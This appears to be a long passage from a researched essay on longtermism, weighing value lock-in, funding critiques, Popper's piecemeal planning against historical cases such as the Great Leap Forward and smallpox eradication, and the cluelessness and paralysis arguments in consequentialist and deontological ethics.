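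Nobody can steer a large asteroid into Earth today. Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun* reports that when NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into one of a pair of asteroids, it lengthened the pair's orbit around the sun by about 150 milliseconds. For now, an honest mistake may be a greater worry than deliberate misuse. AlphaGalileo's *Look Out for the Keyhole* describes small regions of space where a planet's gravity can bend a passing asteroid's path so that it returns and hits the planet years later. A badly aimed deflection could push an asteroid through one. The researchers are working out where on an asteroid's surface a spacecraft should strike to make that least likely, which is the kind of checking Persson and Savulescu's argument calls for.

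Waiting adds little risk in the case of asteroids because large impacts are so rare, but it may add much more for other dangers. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), mention laboratories that create dangerous pathogens to develop treatments before a pandemic. A pathogen could escape before the treatment exists, but a natural pandemic could also arrive while researchers wait for safer methods. Sagan and Ostro's advice to put off the dangerous part therefore does not apply to such research.

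### Making a mistake permanent

Better values help the far future only if they last, so planners have a reason to make their reforms hard to undo. If they choose the wrong values, that mistake will also be hard to undo.

MacAskill himself worries that a plan to improve the long-run future could lock in bad values. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in, he says, the world would still have slavery. He thinks values are often flexible early on and rigid later. For example, early Christians might have taken various attitudes to infanticide, but the one they settled on lasted for well over a thousand years. A generation living in a flexible period could therefore have great influence without being especially wise.

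If people lock in nothing and let later generations decide, a group without the same scruples could lock in its own values. MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" is that people must lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Persson and Savulescu doubt that this would be stable, since a tolerant society has to tolerate opponents of tolerance, who may win.

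Whether reformers should lock in their values now or wait depends on how much further debate would improve their judgement and how likely fanatics are to take over in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that reformers have a 70 per cent chance of being right today about which values should last, and that another century of open debate would raise it to 85 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that fanatics take over during that century and lock in bad values, waiting gives a 76.5 per cent chance of good values (0.9 × 0.85), which is better than acting now. If the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent, waiting gives only 68 per cent, and acting now is better. Reformers tend to be confident in their own values and afraid of their opponents, both of which make them more likely to act too early.

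This danger applies much less to preventing extinction. MacAskill notes that people can later change their minds about preserving something, but not about letting it be destroyed. If humanity survives, it can still revise its values. Measures taken to ensure survival may be harder to reverse, though, because a world authority set up to police dangerous research could remain in power long after the threat had passed.

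### Who pays for concern about the future

Money spent on the far future is not available for anything else. Kaspersen and Wallach argue that resources devoted to future pandemics cannot also be used to treat today's preventable diseases, and that the benefits of treatment are certain while the benefits to future generations are speculative. They think it would be absurd to devote a quarter of human resources to stopping asteroids, but clearly worthwhile to devote some fraction.

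Sagan and Ostro's figures give a rough idea of that fraction. They spread the 1.5 billion deaths from a large impact over 500,000 years, which gives 3,000 deaths a year, against about 3 million a year from smoking at the time. Asteroids are a minor problem by that standard, but the survey was expected to cost only $300 million over 30 years, a period in which impacts would kill 90,000 people on average. If the survey could prevent all those deaths, it would cost about $3,300 for each one, slightly less than the $4,000 it takes to save a life with bednets. This comparison favors the survey because it leaves out the cost of any deflection and assumes that the survey works from the first day. Even so, spending to prevent extinction need not be a bad bargain for people now alive.

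Defenders of longtermism can therefore say that the two kinds of spending often go together, but not everyone who holds the view can give that reply. If donors move money from bednets to work on AI, they are doing what strong longtermism recommends, so evidence of this shift won't trouble someone who believes the theory. The disagreement is then about whether the theory is true.

A second charge is that concern for the far future protects powerful interests. Kaspersen and Wallach imagine a billionaire whose technology does harm now and could wipe out humanity later. To avoid regulation, the billionaire might pay thinkers to talk about the distant danger, so that the public feels someone is dealing with the big problem and overlooks the present harm. Kaspersen and Wallach say that institutes studying the existential risks of advanced AI get much of their money from the people building it.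 They say that MacAskill and others have good intentions, but they worry about how other people could use the ideas.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a harsher criticism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She contends that the movement attracts rich donors because it never questions the economic system that made them rich. She says MacAskill and Ord consider clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements as responses to climate change, but not deep social change, and that they treat the problem as less urgent because it probably won't kill everyone. She also reports that the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation while he was one of the fund's advisers.

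Some effective altruists reply that their method allows them to support movements for social change if those movements do the most good. Crary answers that a method built on impartial measurement cannot recognise injustice properly, because one must know a group's history to understand how others have wronged it. MacAskill does write that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as rhetoric because he goes on to recommend donating to effective charities. MacAskill has also suggested that the world might want to regulate or slow down some areas of AI, which is unlikely to suit the billionaire in Kaspersen and Wallach's example.

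Neither essay measures how much money concern for the far future has diverted from present needs. Crary writes that groups linked to effective altruism were directing over $400 million a year, but this total includes work on poverty and animals, and it does not show what the donors would otherwise have funded. For example, a donor who gives to pandemic research instead of buying a yacht has taken nothing from the poor. The grants from FTX's fund are better evidence for a narrower complaint, that people who advise on spending for the future may also benefit from it.

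Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, suggests a way to avoid the choice. He argues that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the future as almost anything else, and if it isn't, the help will still have done good. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate favors work on AI instead, though they concede that the estimate lacks hard evidence.

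## What does the record of large social plans show?

Singer advises relieving present suffering and trusting that this helps the future too. The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion about politics for a different reason. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that people can learn to remedy particular evils by trial and error, but cannot learn to rebuild a whole society that way.

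### One institution at a time

Popper's "piecemeal engineer" looks for the most urgent evils in a society and changes one institution at a time to reduce them, for example by introducing unemployment insurance. His "utopian engineer" decides what the ideal society would look like and then reorganises everything to reach it. A piecemeal change can still be very large. A new tax, for example, affects a whole country but leaves its other institutions in place. Popper even thought that institutions to prevent war between states, which many people dismissed as utopian, would not be very difficult to set up.

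A government that changes one tax and sees factories close has some idea why, but if it changes land ownership, schools, courts and prices in the same year and the harvest fails, any of those changes could be the cause. People who have made sacrifices for a plan will also be reluctant to admit that it was wrong. Rebuilding a society takes longer than a planner's working life, so successors with different ideals may change direction and waste the first generation's sacrifices.

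Popper expected that plans to rebuild society would lead to dictatorship. People can usually agree that hunger is bad, but he saw no rational method for deciding what a perfect society is, so planners who disagree about it end up using force. Rebuilding also disrupts most people's lives for years, and a government that means to finish it has to ignore many complaints. It will suppress the reasonable ones along with the rest, and then it can't find out whether the plan is working.

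Defenders of large plans reply that socialism in one village would show nothing about socialism in a country. Popper answered that an engineer can design a whole factory only because earlier engineers made thousands of small mistakes, and that large-scale planning works only within the range of such experience. His reply is weaker where institutions depend on each other. For example, a government that frees the price of grain but still bans private trade will learn little about free prices.

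### Two failures

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward to industrialise China within a few years. Officials moved farm workers into industry and merged farms into communes, which stored all the grain and fed people in communal kitchens. A famine followed from 1959 to 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. Scholars most often cite about 30 million, according to the paper *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*

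Meng and colleagues found that after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person. They argue that this happened because the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the harvest came in.

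Suppose two provinces have equal populations and each needs 70 units of grain to survive. Officials expect harvests of 300 and 200 units and set quotas of 150 and 50, which would leave each province with 150. Then both harvests fall by 30 per cent, to 210 and 140, but the quotas stay the same. The richer province is left with 60 units and the poorer one with 90. The richer province starves, even though the two together have 150 units and need only 140.

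Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Another cause was that officials lied about yields to please their superiors, which pushed the quotas up. *Aftershock*, a paper on Chinese executives who lived through the famine, reports that the official death rate in Anhui province rose from 0.91 per cent in 1957 to 6.86 per cent in 1960.

Tanzania's plan began more gently. At independence about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to form villages where the state could provide schools, clinics and tractors, but according to Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, he at first insisted that nobody should be forced to move. By 1973 only about 2 million people lived in such villages, and in December Nyerere made moving to them compulsory. Police and militia loaded families onto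 trucks and burned many houses so that the owners could not return. Nyerere reported 9.1 million villagers by June 1975 and about 13 million later.

Roughly 60 per cent of the new villages were on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming. From 1973 to 1975 Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food, at a cost that Nyerere said would have bought every family a cow. Drought caused part of the shortage, but officials had little reason to notice the part that villagisation was causing, because their careers depended on how many people they moved.

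Tanzania also had something close to a piecemeal experiment. From 1960, young activists in the Ruvuma region founded cooperative villages, eventually fifteen, each with its own arrangements, and Nyerere held one of them up as a model. When the government ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that the crop was unprofitable. In 1968 the ruling party banned their association and seized its assets. Scott admits that outside money makes it hard to tell how well the villages were doing, and the ban ended the experiment before anyone could find out.

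Scott thinks that the worst planning disasters require four conditions together:

- The state simplifies society so that officials can record and control it, for example by putting people in numbered plots along a road.
- The planners have an uncritical faith that science and technology can redesign social life, which Scott calls high modernism.
- The state is authoritarian and willing to use force.
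- Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or colonial rule.

In his view, such plans fail because they leave out practical knowledge. Workers can almost stop a factory by following its rules exactly, because production depends on habits and improvisations that nobody has written down. Tanzanian farmers knew which land would flood and which crops grew well together, but the agricultural officers often overruled them.

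*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that Scott's explanation is like blaming a wildfire on dry brush, drought, strong winds and an arsonist, when the arsonist, here authoritarian government, deserves most of the blame. Scott himself says that high modernism can lead to useful reform in parliamentary countries, where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens. A charitable foundation has no police, but the concern still applies to it, because the farmers whose rain it alters cannot vote out its staff or stop its aircraft. They have hardly more power over the plan than Tanzanian villagers had over theirs.

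### Two successes

When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. A team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine had already tried searching for cases and vaccinating the people around each one, and the outbreak ended with far fewer vaccinations than the plan required. The organisation then made this method central to the campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated.

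The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million. If the disease had gone on killing 2 million people a year, it would have killed about 90 million since 1980, although ordinary vaccination would surely have prevented some of those deaths. In India and Bangladesh in the 1970s, the campaign's vaccinators sometimes used force, breaking into houses at night and holding people down.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a danger that scientists had predicted before anyone observed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of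 the century.

Governments have revised the treaty repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to phase the gases out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates from its models that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

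| | Great Leap Forward | Tanzanian villages | Smallpox eradication | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Officials exaggerated harvests | Officials counted people moved | Staff searched for remaining cases | Expert panels report at least every four years |
| Reversibility | Quotas could change, but too late for the dead | Some people moved back, but had lost homes and harvests | Methods could change; the result was meant to last for ever | Governments can revise the limits; ozone takes decades to recover |
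| Consent | Peasants had no say | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Governments agreed; some individuals resisted | Governments agreed, under some pressure from trade rules |
| Clarity of aim | Many ambitious targets at once | Clear numbers, but a poor measure of welfare | No cases anywhere | Dated limits on named chemicals |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures was feedback. Smallpox officials offered cash rewards to anyone who reported a case, while Chinese officials risked their careers by reporting bad news. A clear aim helped only when it was close to what people wanted. Eradicating smallpox was an improvement in itself, but creating 7,684 villages could count as a success even if the people in them went hungry.

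The other two comparisons are less clear-cut. Smallpox eradication was meant to be irreversible, and nobody regards that as a fault. The staff could still change their methods along the way, and that was what mattered. Consent was incomplete in this campaign too. Vaccinators broke down some families' doors, and the campaign's success does not show that those families had no complaint.

Both worldwide successes were piecemeal in Popper's sense, since each dealt with one evil and left most institutions alone. They therefore support his distinction but give little encouragement to anyone who wants to choose the values of the distant future.

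### What happens to large projects

Four famous cases cannot show how often large plans fail. The researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected a much larger sample of physical and technical projects, such as dams, Olympic Games and nuclear power stations. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* puts it at more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910. Flyvbjerg and Gardner, in *How Big Things Get Done*, report these results:

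| Target | Share of projects that met it |
|---|---|
| On budget | nearly 48% |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

The Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* gives an earlier and even lower estimate of one success in a thousand. It assumes that one project in ten meets each of three targets and multiplies the three rates. This treats the targets as independent, though a project that finishes late will often cost more as well. Private firms do no better than governments, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023).

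These figures measure how often the planners' forecasts were right. A hospital that opens six months late misses its target but may still save thousands of lives. The Cato article, however, cites an evaluation of the Channel Tunnel that concluded the British economy would have been better off without it.

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) describes a "survival of the unfittest", in which the worst projects get built. Funders who choose the proposals that look best on paper tend to pick those with the most underestimated costs and the most exaggerated benefits. Donors who rank causes by expected lives saved per dollar face the same danger, especially if the top-ranked cause also has the least evidence behind it.

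Most of these projects took years or decades, after which people could compare the results with the forecast. Nobody can yet do this for plans meant to improve the year 3000. Their forecasts are presumably worse, but nobody can say by how much. The foundation's staff also need to know how often a protective measure increases the danger it was supposed to reduce, and these results do not show that. A cost overrun matters less, because the cooling programme would still save far more lives in expectation than it took, even at twice the planned cost.

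### "It will only make things worse"

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people predict such reversals far too readily. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he traced two centuries of arguments for what he called the perversity thesis, the claim that an attempt to improve society will produce the opposite of the intended result. Opponents said this about the French Revolution, votes for ordinary people and the welfare state. English critics of the Poor Laws, for example, said that helping the poor created more poverty. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought they did so much less often than their opponents claimed.

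He found stock arguments among reformers too, including the claim that disaster will follow unless people act at once. Someone who hears either argument should ask for details. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap, including its inflated production figures. Mao dismissed him, and the worst of the famine came the following spring. Peng's complaint was a familiar kind, but he pointed to a fault that Mao could have checked.

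Scott's evidence has a related weakness. He chose disasters and looked for what they had in common, which cannot show how often the same conditions lead to something better. Meiji Japan would be a good test. After 1868 its rulers abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, and crushed a rebellion, and most historians still count the result as a successful modernisation. Popper could answer that Japan's rulers copied institutions that other countries had already tried. But if every success is classified as piecemeal after the fact, his theory no longer predicts anything.

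Choosing only successes would be as misleading as choosing only failures. The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, had a clear aim and the agreement of many governments. The organization gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticides.

The harm from not carrying out a plan is even harder to find. In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved funding for the smallpox campaign by only two votes. If it had instead delayed the campaign by ten years, perhaps 20 million more people would have died, and histories of planning disasters would not have mentioned the vote.

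### When nobody would be left to learn

Popper wanted people to make mistakes small enough to recover from. Bostrom has argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. The ozone treaty is only limited reassurance. Governments had a prediction of ozone loss in 1974, but they did not agree on international cuts until after the ozone had visibly thinned, and some dangers may have no such visible warning.

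Yet people can practise many of the measures against a catastrophe without going through one. Ordinary outbreaks test disease surveillance and vaccine production every year. Laboratories can report leaks that hurt nobody, and armies can study false alarms, such as the one in 1983 when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. People can improve these measures step by step, and much of this work would be useful even if the catastrophe never came. But it may not prepare them for a catastrophe that differs from the smaller events. A system that copes well with influenza might fail against a disease designed to evade it.

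Other measures are hard to test on a small scale. A ban on a dangerous kind of research may achieve little if one capable country doesn't join, so a trial among a few willing countries would not show whether a worldwide ban could work.

The foundation could start its cooling programme by lowering the world's temperature by perhaps a twentieth of a degree. If a war then grounded the aircraft, only that much warming would return. But the world's average temperature naturally varies by more than that from year to year, and rainfall in any one region varies far more. The staff might have to watch for decades before they could tell whether they had changed the rain on anybody's farm. They could get an answer sooner by cooling the planet more, but that would expose farmers to the full danger before anyone knew how bad it was.

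## What follows if nobody can foresee the remote effects of an act?

If the foundation's staff watched the rain for long enough, they might learn which farms their programme had made drier, but they would never learn who owed their existence to it. Suppose a pilot driving to the airfield holds up a few other cars, and one of the drivers gets home slightly later. If he and his wife conceive a child that night, it will probably be a different child than the one they would otherwise have had, because a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm reaches the egg. That child will in turn delay other people, and perhaps have children of her own, so the change spreads with every generation.

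In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialism is inadequate because people cannot foresee the remote effects of their acts. In an example adapted from his, a doctor many centuries ago saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell 2023) breaks Lenman's argument into three premises. The first is that nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of an act will be. The second is that if consequentialism is true, what people ought to do depends on those effects. The third is that a moral theory is inadequate if it gives people reasons that they have no way of discovering.

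*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) gives some idea of how large the unforeseen effects are. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal crash. Once a trip to the supermarket has replaced a few hundred future motorists with different ones, it has probably caused several fatal crashes and prevented about as many.

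### When the unknown effects cancel

Consequentialists usually reply that people should go by expected value. Suppose that saving a child's life is equally likely to lead, by some route that nobody could trace, to a million extra deaths or to a million fewer. The expected value of saving the child is then

1 + (0.5 × 1,000,000) − (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 1 life.

The unknown effects are enormous, but they drop out of the sum, and the child's life is what remains.

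Lenman objected that this relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever the evidence doesn't favour one of them. Philosophers distrust the general form of that rule, partly because its results can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Hilary Greaves answers that a restricted version is clearly reasonable here. Nobody has any reason to think that saving this particular child is more likely to cause a genocide in three thousand years than to prevent one. She calls such cases "simple cluelessness".

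Lenman also thought that one life must be an extremely weak reason when so much else is at stake. Chappell says this confuses how much a life matters with how much else is at stake. The child's life will almost never decide which act turns out better overall, but an act's expected value doesn't measure its chance of turning out better. A 10 per cent chance of saving a million people has a higher expected value than saving one person for certain, even though saving the one person will turn out better nine times in ten.

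A further objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the calculation gives zero both when someone knows an act will make no difference and when they have no idea whether it will be wonderful or terrible, even though these situations are very different. Chappell accepts that they differ but thinks the difference should be reflected in people's attitudes rather than in the calculation. Someone who has no idea how an act will turn out should feel much more anxious and badly want more information. If no more information is available, that anxiety is no reason to let the child die.

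Even if all these replies failed, consequentialism wouldn't obviously be false. If someone had to push a lever left or right, knowing only that the fate of the world depended on it, no theory could help them choose. It would still be odd to infer that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Chappell adds that any plausible theory gives some weight to consequences, so other moral theorists face the same ignorance.

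### When the reasons conflict

Greaves calls a second kind of case complex cluelessness. In these cases there are reasons to expect good long-run effects, reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, if preventing malaria deaths permanently increases the world's population, some people will think that good and others will worry about overcrowding. The two considerations don't cancel like heads and tails, because each is a reason to expect a systematic effect.

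Attempts to reduce existential risk often have this structure. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, recalls that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, hoping to steer the AI industry towards safety. When they complained about the company in late 2023, they lost their places on its board. Thorstad suggests that their money may turn out to have helped a company build dangerous systems.

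Before making such a grant, a donor would have to weigh two possible effects. Influence over a leading company might make the industry more careful, but the extra money might make it move faster. Suppose the grant would lower the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point if the influence mattered more and raise it by the same amount if the money did. At even odds, the expected change is zero, but the evidence gives no reason to think the odds are exactly even. If the chance of the good result is 51 per cent, the grant saves an expected 16,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If the chance is 49 per cent, it causes an expected 16,000 deaths. A donor would need implausibly fine judgement to tell a 51 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one.

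(*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes Greaves's distinction itself and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the shopper may be in much the same trouble as the donor.)

Andreas Mogensen developed a stronger version of the worry in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). A donor who cannot honestly settle on one probability might use a range instead, say from 30 to 70 per cent. The expected effect of the grant then runs from 320,000 lives lost to 320,000 saved. Mogensen considers a permissive rule on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range. Neither making the grant nor refusing it does better on every probability, so both are acceptable and the rule does not help the donor choose between them.

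The problem could also affect ordinary charity. Chappell worries that, on this approach, people might have no more reason to support the Against Malaria Foundation than an imaginary For Malaria Foundation, which he takes as a reason to doubt the wide ranges. He thinks that reasons nobody can assess cannot guide anyone, even in complex cases. Saving a child appears to do one life's worth of good, and a sceptic who wants to change that estimate has to supply a better one.

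This reply is persuasive about bednets, which have a visible benefit even when the donor sets their other effects aside. It is much less persuasive about the grant to OpenAI, because the donor makes that grant for the sake of its disputed effects and there is hardly any other benefit to count. So the reply answers the cluelessness objection for everyday good deeds, but offers little defense of many of the projects that longtermists care about most. Chappell also thinks that whether to investigate further depends on how much money is involved. Someone giving a few hundred dollars can reasonably ignore the question of overpopulation, but the foundation, with $200 million to spend, probably cannot.

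### How far ahead people can predict

The donor's position would improve if people were good at predicting distant effects. Thorstad thinks they mostly aren't, and that longtermism is therefore true of far fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. He accepts that the best option's expected long-term benefits are sometimes greater than any available short-term effects, but gives three reasons to expect this to be rare.

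The first is that few acts have lasting effects. Economists who studied the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the worst-hit and least affected areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Apparent exceptions include the African slave trade, which may have reduced trust in the regions that lost the most people, and the introduction of the plough, which may have shaped the division of work between men and women. Thorstad replies that other researchers dispute many such findings, and that most of the causes, such as the enslavement of millions of people, had short-term effects of comparable importance.

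These studies cover decades or centuries and mostly measure things like income, so they can't show that nothing lasts for a million years. They are also mostly about places that recovered, and humanity would not recover from extinction.

Thorstad's second reason is that the good and bad effects of an act tend to cancel when people know little about either. Few studies have examined forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. He knows of no studies of forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields, and many professional forecasters refuse to make forecasts that long. Longtermists also have to predict how good the future will be, which depends on health, freedom, population and much else. Estimating how many malaria deaths a delivery of bed nets will prevent is far easier.

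He illustrates how little a weak forecast should change anyone's mind with a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing any forecast, suppose that a donor thinks the value of an act is as likely to be negative as positive, with a normal distribution around zero and a standard deviation of u. The forecast equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of e. The donor should then multiply the forecast by

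D = 1 / (1 + e²/u²).

If u and e are both ten lives, D is one half, so the donor should treat a forecast of 20 lives saved as 10. If u stays at ten and e is a hundred, D is about one hundredth, so the donor should treat a forecast of 100 lives saved as about one.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Before any evidence comes in, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten lives puts the chance that an act saves more than fifty below one in a million. A longtermist would reject that assumption for an act that might prevent extinction, and Thorstad does not claim that a normal distribution is always appropriate. A noisy forecast of an enormous benefit still deserves a large discount, though nobody can say how large.

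The third reason concerns options that people don't know about. Suppose someone has $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment, on just the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. But nobody could find them, and in practice the donor will choose among half a dozen well-known charities. Probably none of those has astronomical long-run benefits.

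Thorstad accepts that the search for large near-Earth asteroids may escape all three problems. Astronomers have a good record of predicting orbits centuries ahead, and if the search prevented extinction, the effect would certainly last. The US Congress began funding the search in the 1990s, and it has cost $70 million. Thorstad puts this at about $7 for each future life saved, using his lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹³ people. But the figures he lists, one large impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that it causes extinction, seem to give about $42,000 a life, which is worse than bednets. With ten times as many future people, the cost falls to $4,200, about the same as bednets. As in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, the search beats bednets only if the future population is very large.

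Engineered diseases and hostile AI have no comparable record of past impacts to learn from. Thorstad concludes that supporters of work on these risks must make the case for each project and cannot assume that the size of the future is enough to justify it. He doesn't conclude that the work is worthless.

### An argument for doing nothing

Many of the children born in Hiroshima after the war would not have existed if the bomb had never fallen, and they have affected millions of other people. A consequentialist who sees no reason to think that these later effects are better or worse overall can treat them as cancelling out. People who believe in side constraints cannot do this so easily. They usually think that killing one person and saving another leaves a moral debt, and if every trip to the supermarket kills and saves a great many people through its remote effects, each trip adds many such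 debts.

MacAskill and Mogensen build this into an argument that such people ought to do as little as possible. It has six premises:

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
2. A harm that someone does counts for more than an equal benefit that he brings about. A driver may not run over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning. The first premise cannot explain this by itself, because the driver would be actively saving the five, too.
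3. Producing a benefit is not much better, if at all, than letting it happen. If one dose of a drug could save one person in your hands or five in someone else's, you should let the other person have it.
4. Almost every act has vast indirect effects, which matter more in total than the effects one can foresee.
5. Nobody has reason to think that the indirect benefits of an everyday act will outweigh the indirect harms, or that staying at home would lead to more harm than going out.
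6. Someone who sits still merely allows what happens afterwards.

MacAskill and Mogensen introduce the idea with a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves somebody's life, a high roll kills somebody, and the roller gets a dollar either way. They think anyone who accepts the usual constraints must refuse to roll. Driving to the shops for milk is a similar gamble for a small benefit, with many more lives on each side.

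The arithmetic is short. Let the indirect effects of the drive include an expected harm H and an equal expected benefit H, and let harm that one does count double. Driving is then worth

H − 2H = −H.

If the shopper sits still, about as much harm and benefit will come to people anyway, but he merely allows both. Each counts once, and the total is H − H = 0. He should therefore stay where he is unless the groceries are worth more than H, which they aren't if H is a thousand deaths. Even saving a drowning child wouldn't justify going out, since one life is far less than a thousand, and the child's later life will have indirect effects of its own.

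The argument still holds if the indirect benefits far exceed the indirect harms, as they may if most lives contain much more good than bad. Suppose the benefits are 5H. Driving is then worth 5H − 2H = 3H. If the shopper sits still, he allows benefits of 5H and harms of H, which is worth 4H, or H more than driving. The size of the benefit makes no difference because, on the third premise, allowing a benefit is as good as producing it. A milder constraint makes less difference than one might hope. If a harm done counts for only 1 per cent more than a benefit, and H is a thousand deaths, the drive still has to make up for ten deaths.

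MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that people should stay inactive even if they starve. They present this conclusion as a reason to revise one of the beliefs that led to it.

### Finding the faulty premise

Lenman would say that effects which even a very conscientious person could not foresee have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. It can't mean "know for certain", or reckless driving would be permissible. Suppose it means that the probability of harm must exceed some fixed threshold. Now consider a button that gives you a small benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. Before you press it, you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Anyone would reconsider, so a small chance of a large enough harm must count.

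That seems right, but the button might kill a million people and, unlike the drive, has no chance of saving a million. The people it threatens are worse off for being near it, while it is much harder to name anyone whose prospects the shopper has made worse.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, uses this difference to reply. She proposes that when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The drive may kill someone in 2400, but it was just as likely to save that person, so the special objection to doing harm doesn't apply. Her proposal removes the double weight from the calculation above, so the drive is worth no less than sitting still.

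Her view also gives a sensible answer about the farmers under the altered rains. Their risk goes up, and climate models can show roughly which farmers are affected. They therefore keep their special complaint against the foundation, while the pilots may still drive to work.

MacAskill and Mogensen rejected a similar reply, using an example adapted from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose computer keeps it from braking for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. If they are right, an act can violate a constraint even when everyone could expect to benefit from it beforehand.

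People may disagree about the ambulance, however. A vaccine that kills one person in a million and saves many more is also a good bet for everybody, and few people object to offering it. Perhaps the ambulance seems worse because, just before the crash, it could still avoid a particular pedestrian. The shopper is never in that position with anyone in the year 2400. Whether Unruh can forbid rolling the dice depends largely on whom they threaten. If they would kill a healthy person or save a dying one, the roll raises the healthy person's risk and she can forbid it. If everyone is equally likely to be killed or saved, she has to permit it, and some people will find it hard to accept such a roll for a dollar.

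Another way out, which David O'Brien suggests and Chappell (2021) discusses in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, is to limit the constraint to harm that the agent intends or uses as a means. The shopper may then drive, because he neither intends crashes nor uses them. Chappell points out that the same is true of the driver on the narrow path, who gains nothing from the death of the person in the way. Forbidding that killing requires a broader constraint, which brings back the paralysis. The narrow constraint would also remove most of the farmers' protection, since nobody intends their deaths. Unruh's reply seems better on this point.

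Chappell suspects that the constraint feels absurd when applied to distant victims only because nobody can picture them. If so, he thinks, the stronger feeling about nearby victims may not deserve much trust either. Unruh's proposal offers a more respectable explanation for the difference, which is that people near an act can often show it raised their risk.

Other replies appeal to how the harm comes about. Another motorist causes the crash in 2400, so perhaps the shopper has not harmed anyone. MacAskill and Mogensen compare an arms dealer who sells to a brutal dictator, knowing that a rival would otherwise make the sale. The dictator does the killing, but the dealer should still refuse. A long and obscure chain of causes is no excuse either. Suppose a stage magician hands you a button attached to a sealed machine with millions of hidden parts, and tells you that a man in the front row will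 die if you press it. If you press it and he dies, you have killed him. Both cases are convincing, but the agent in each knows what will happen. They don't show that someone who has no such knowledge about any person is in the same position.

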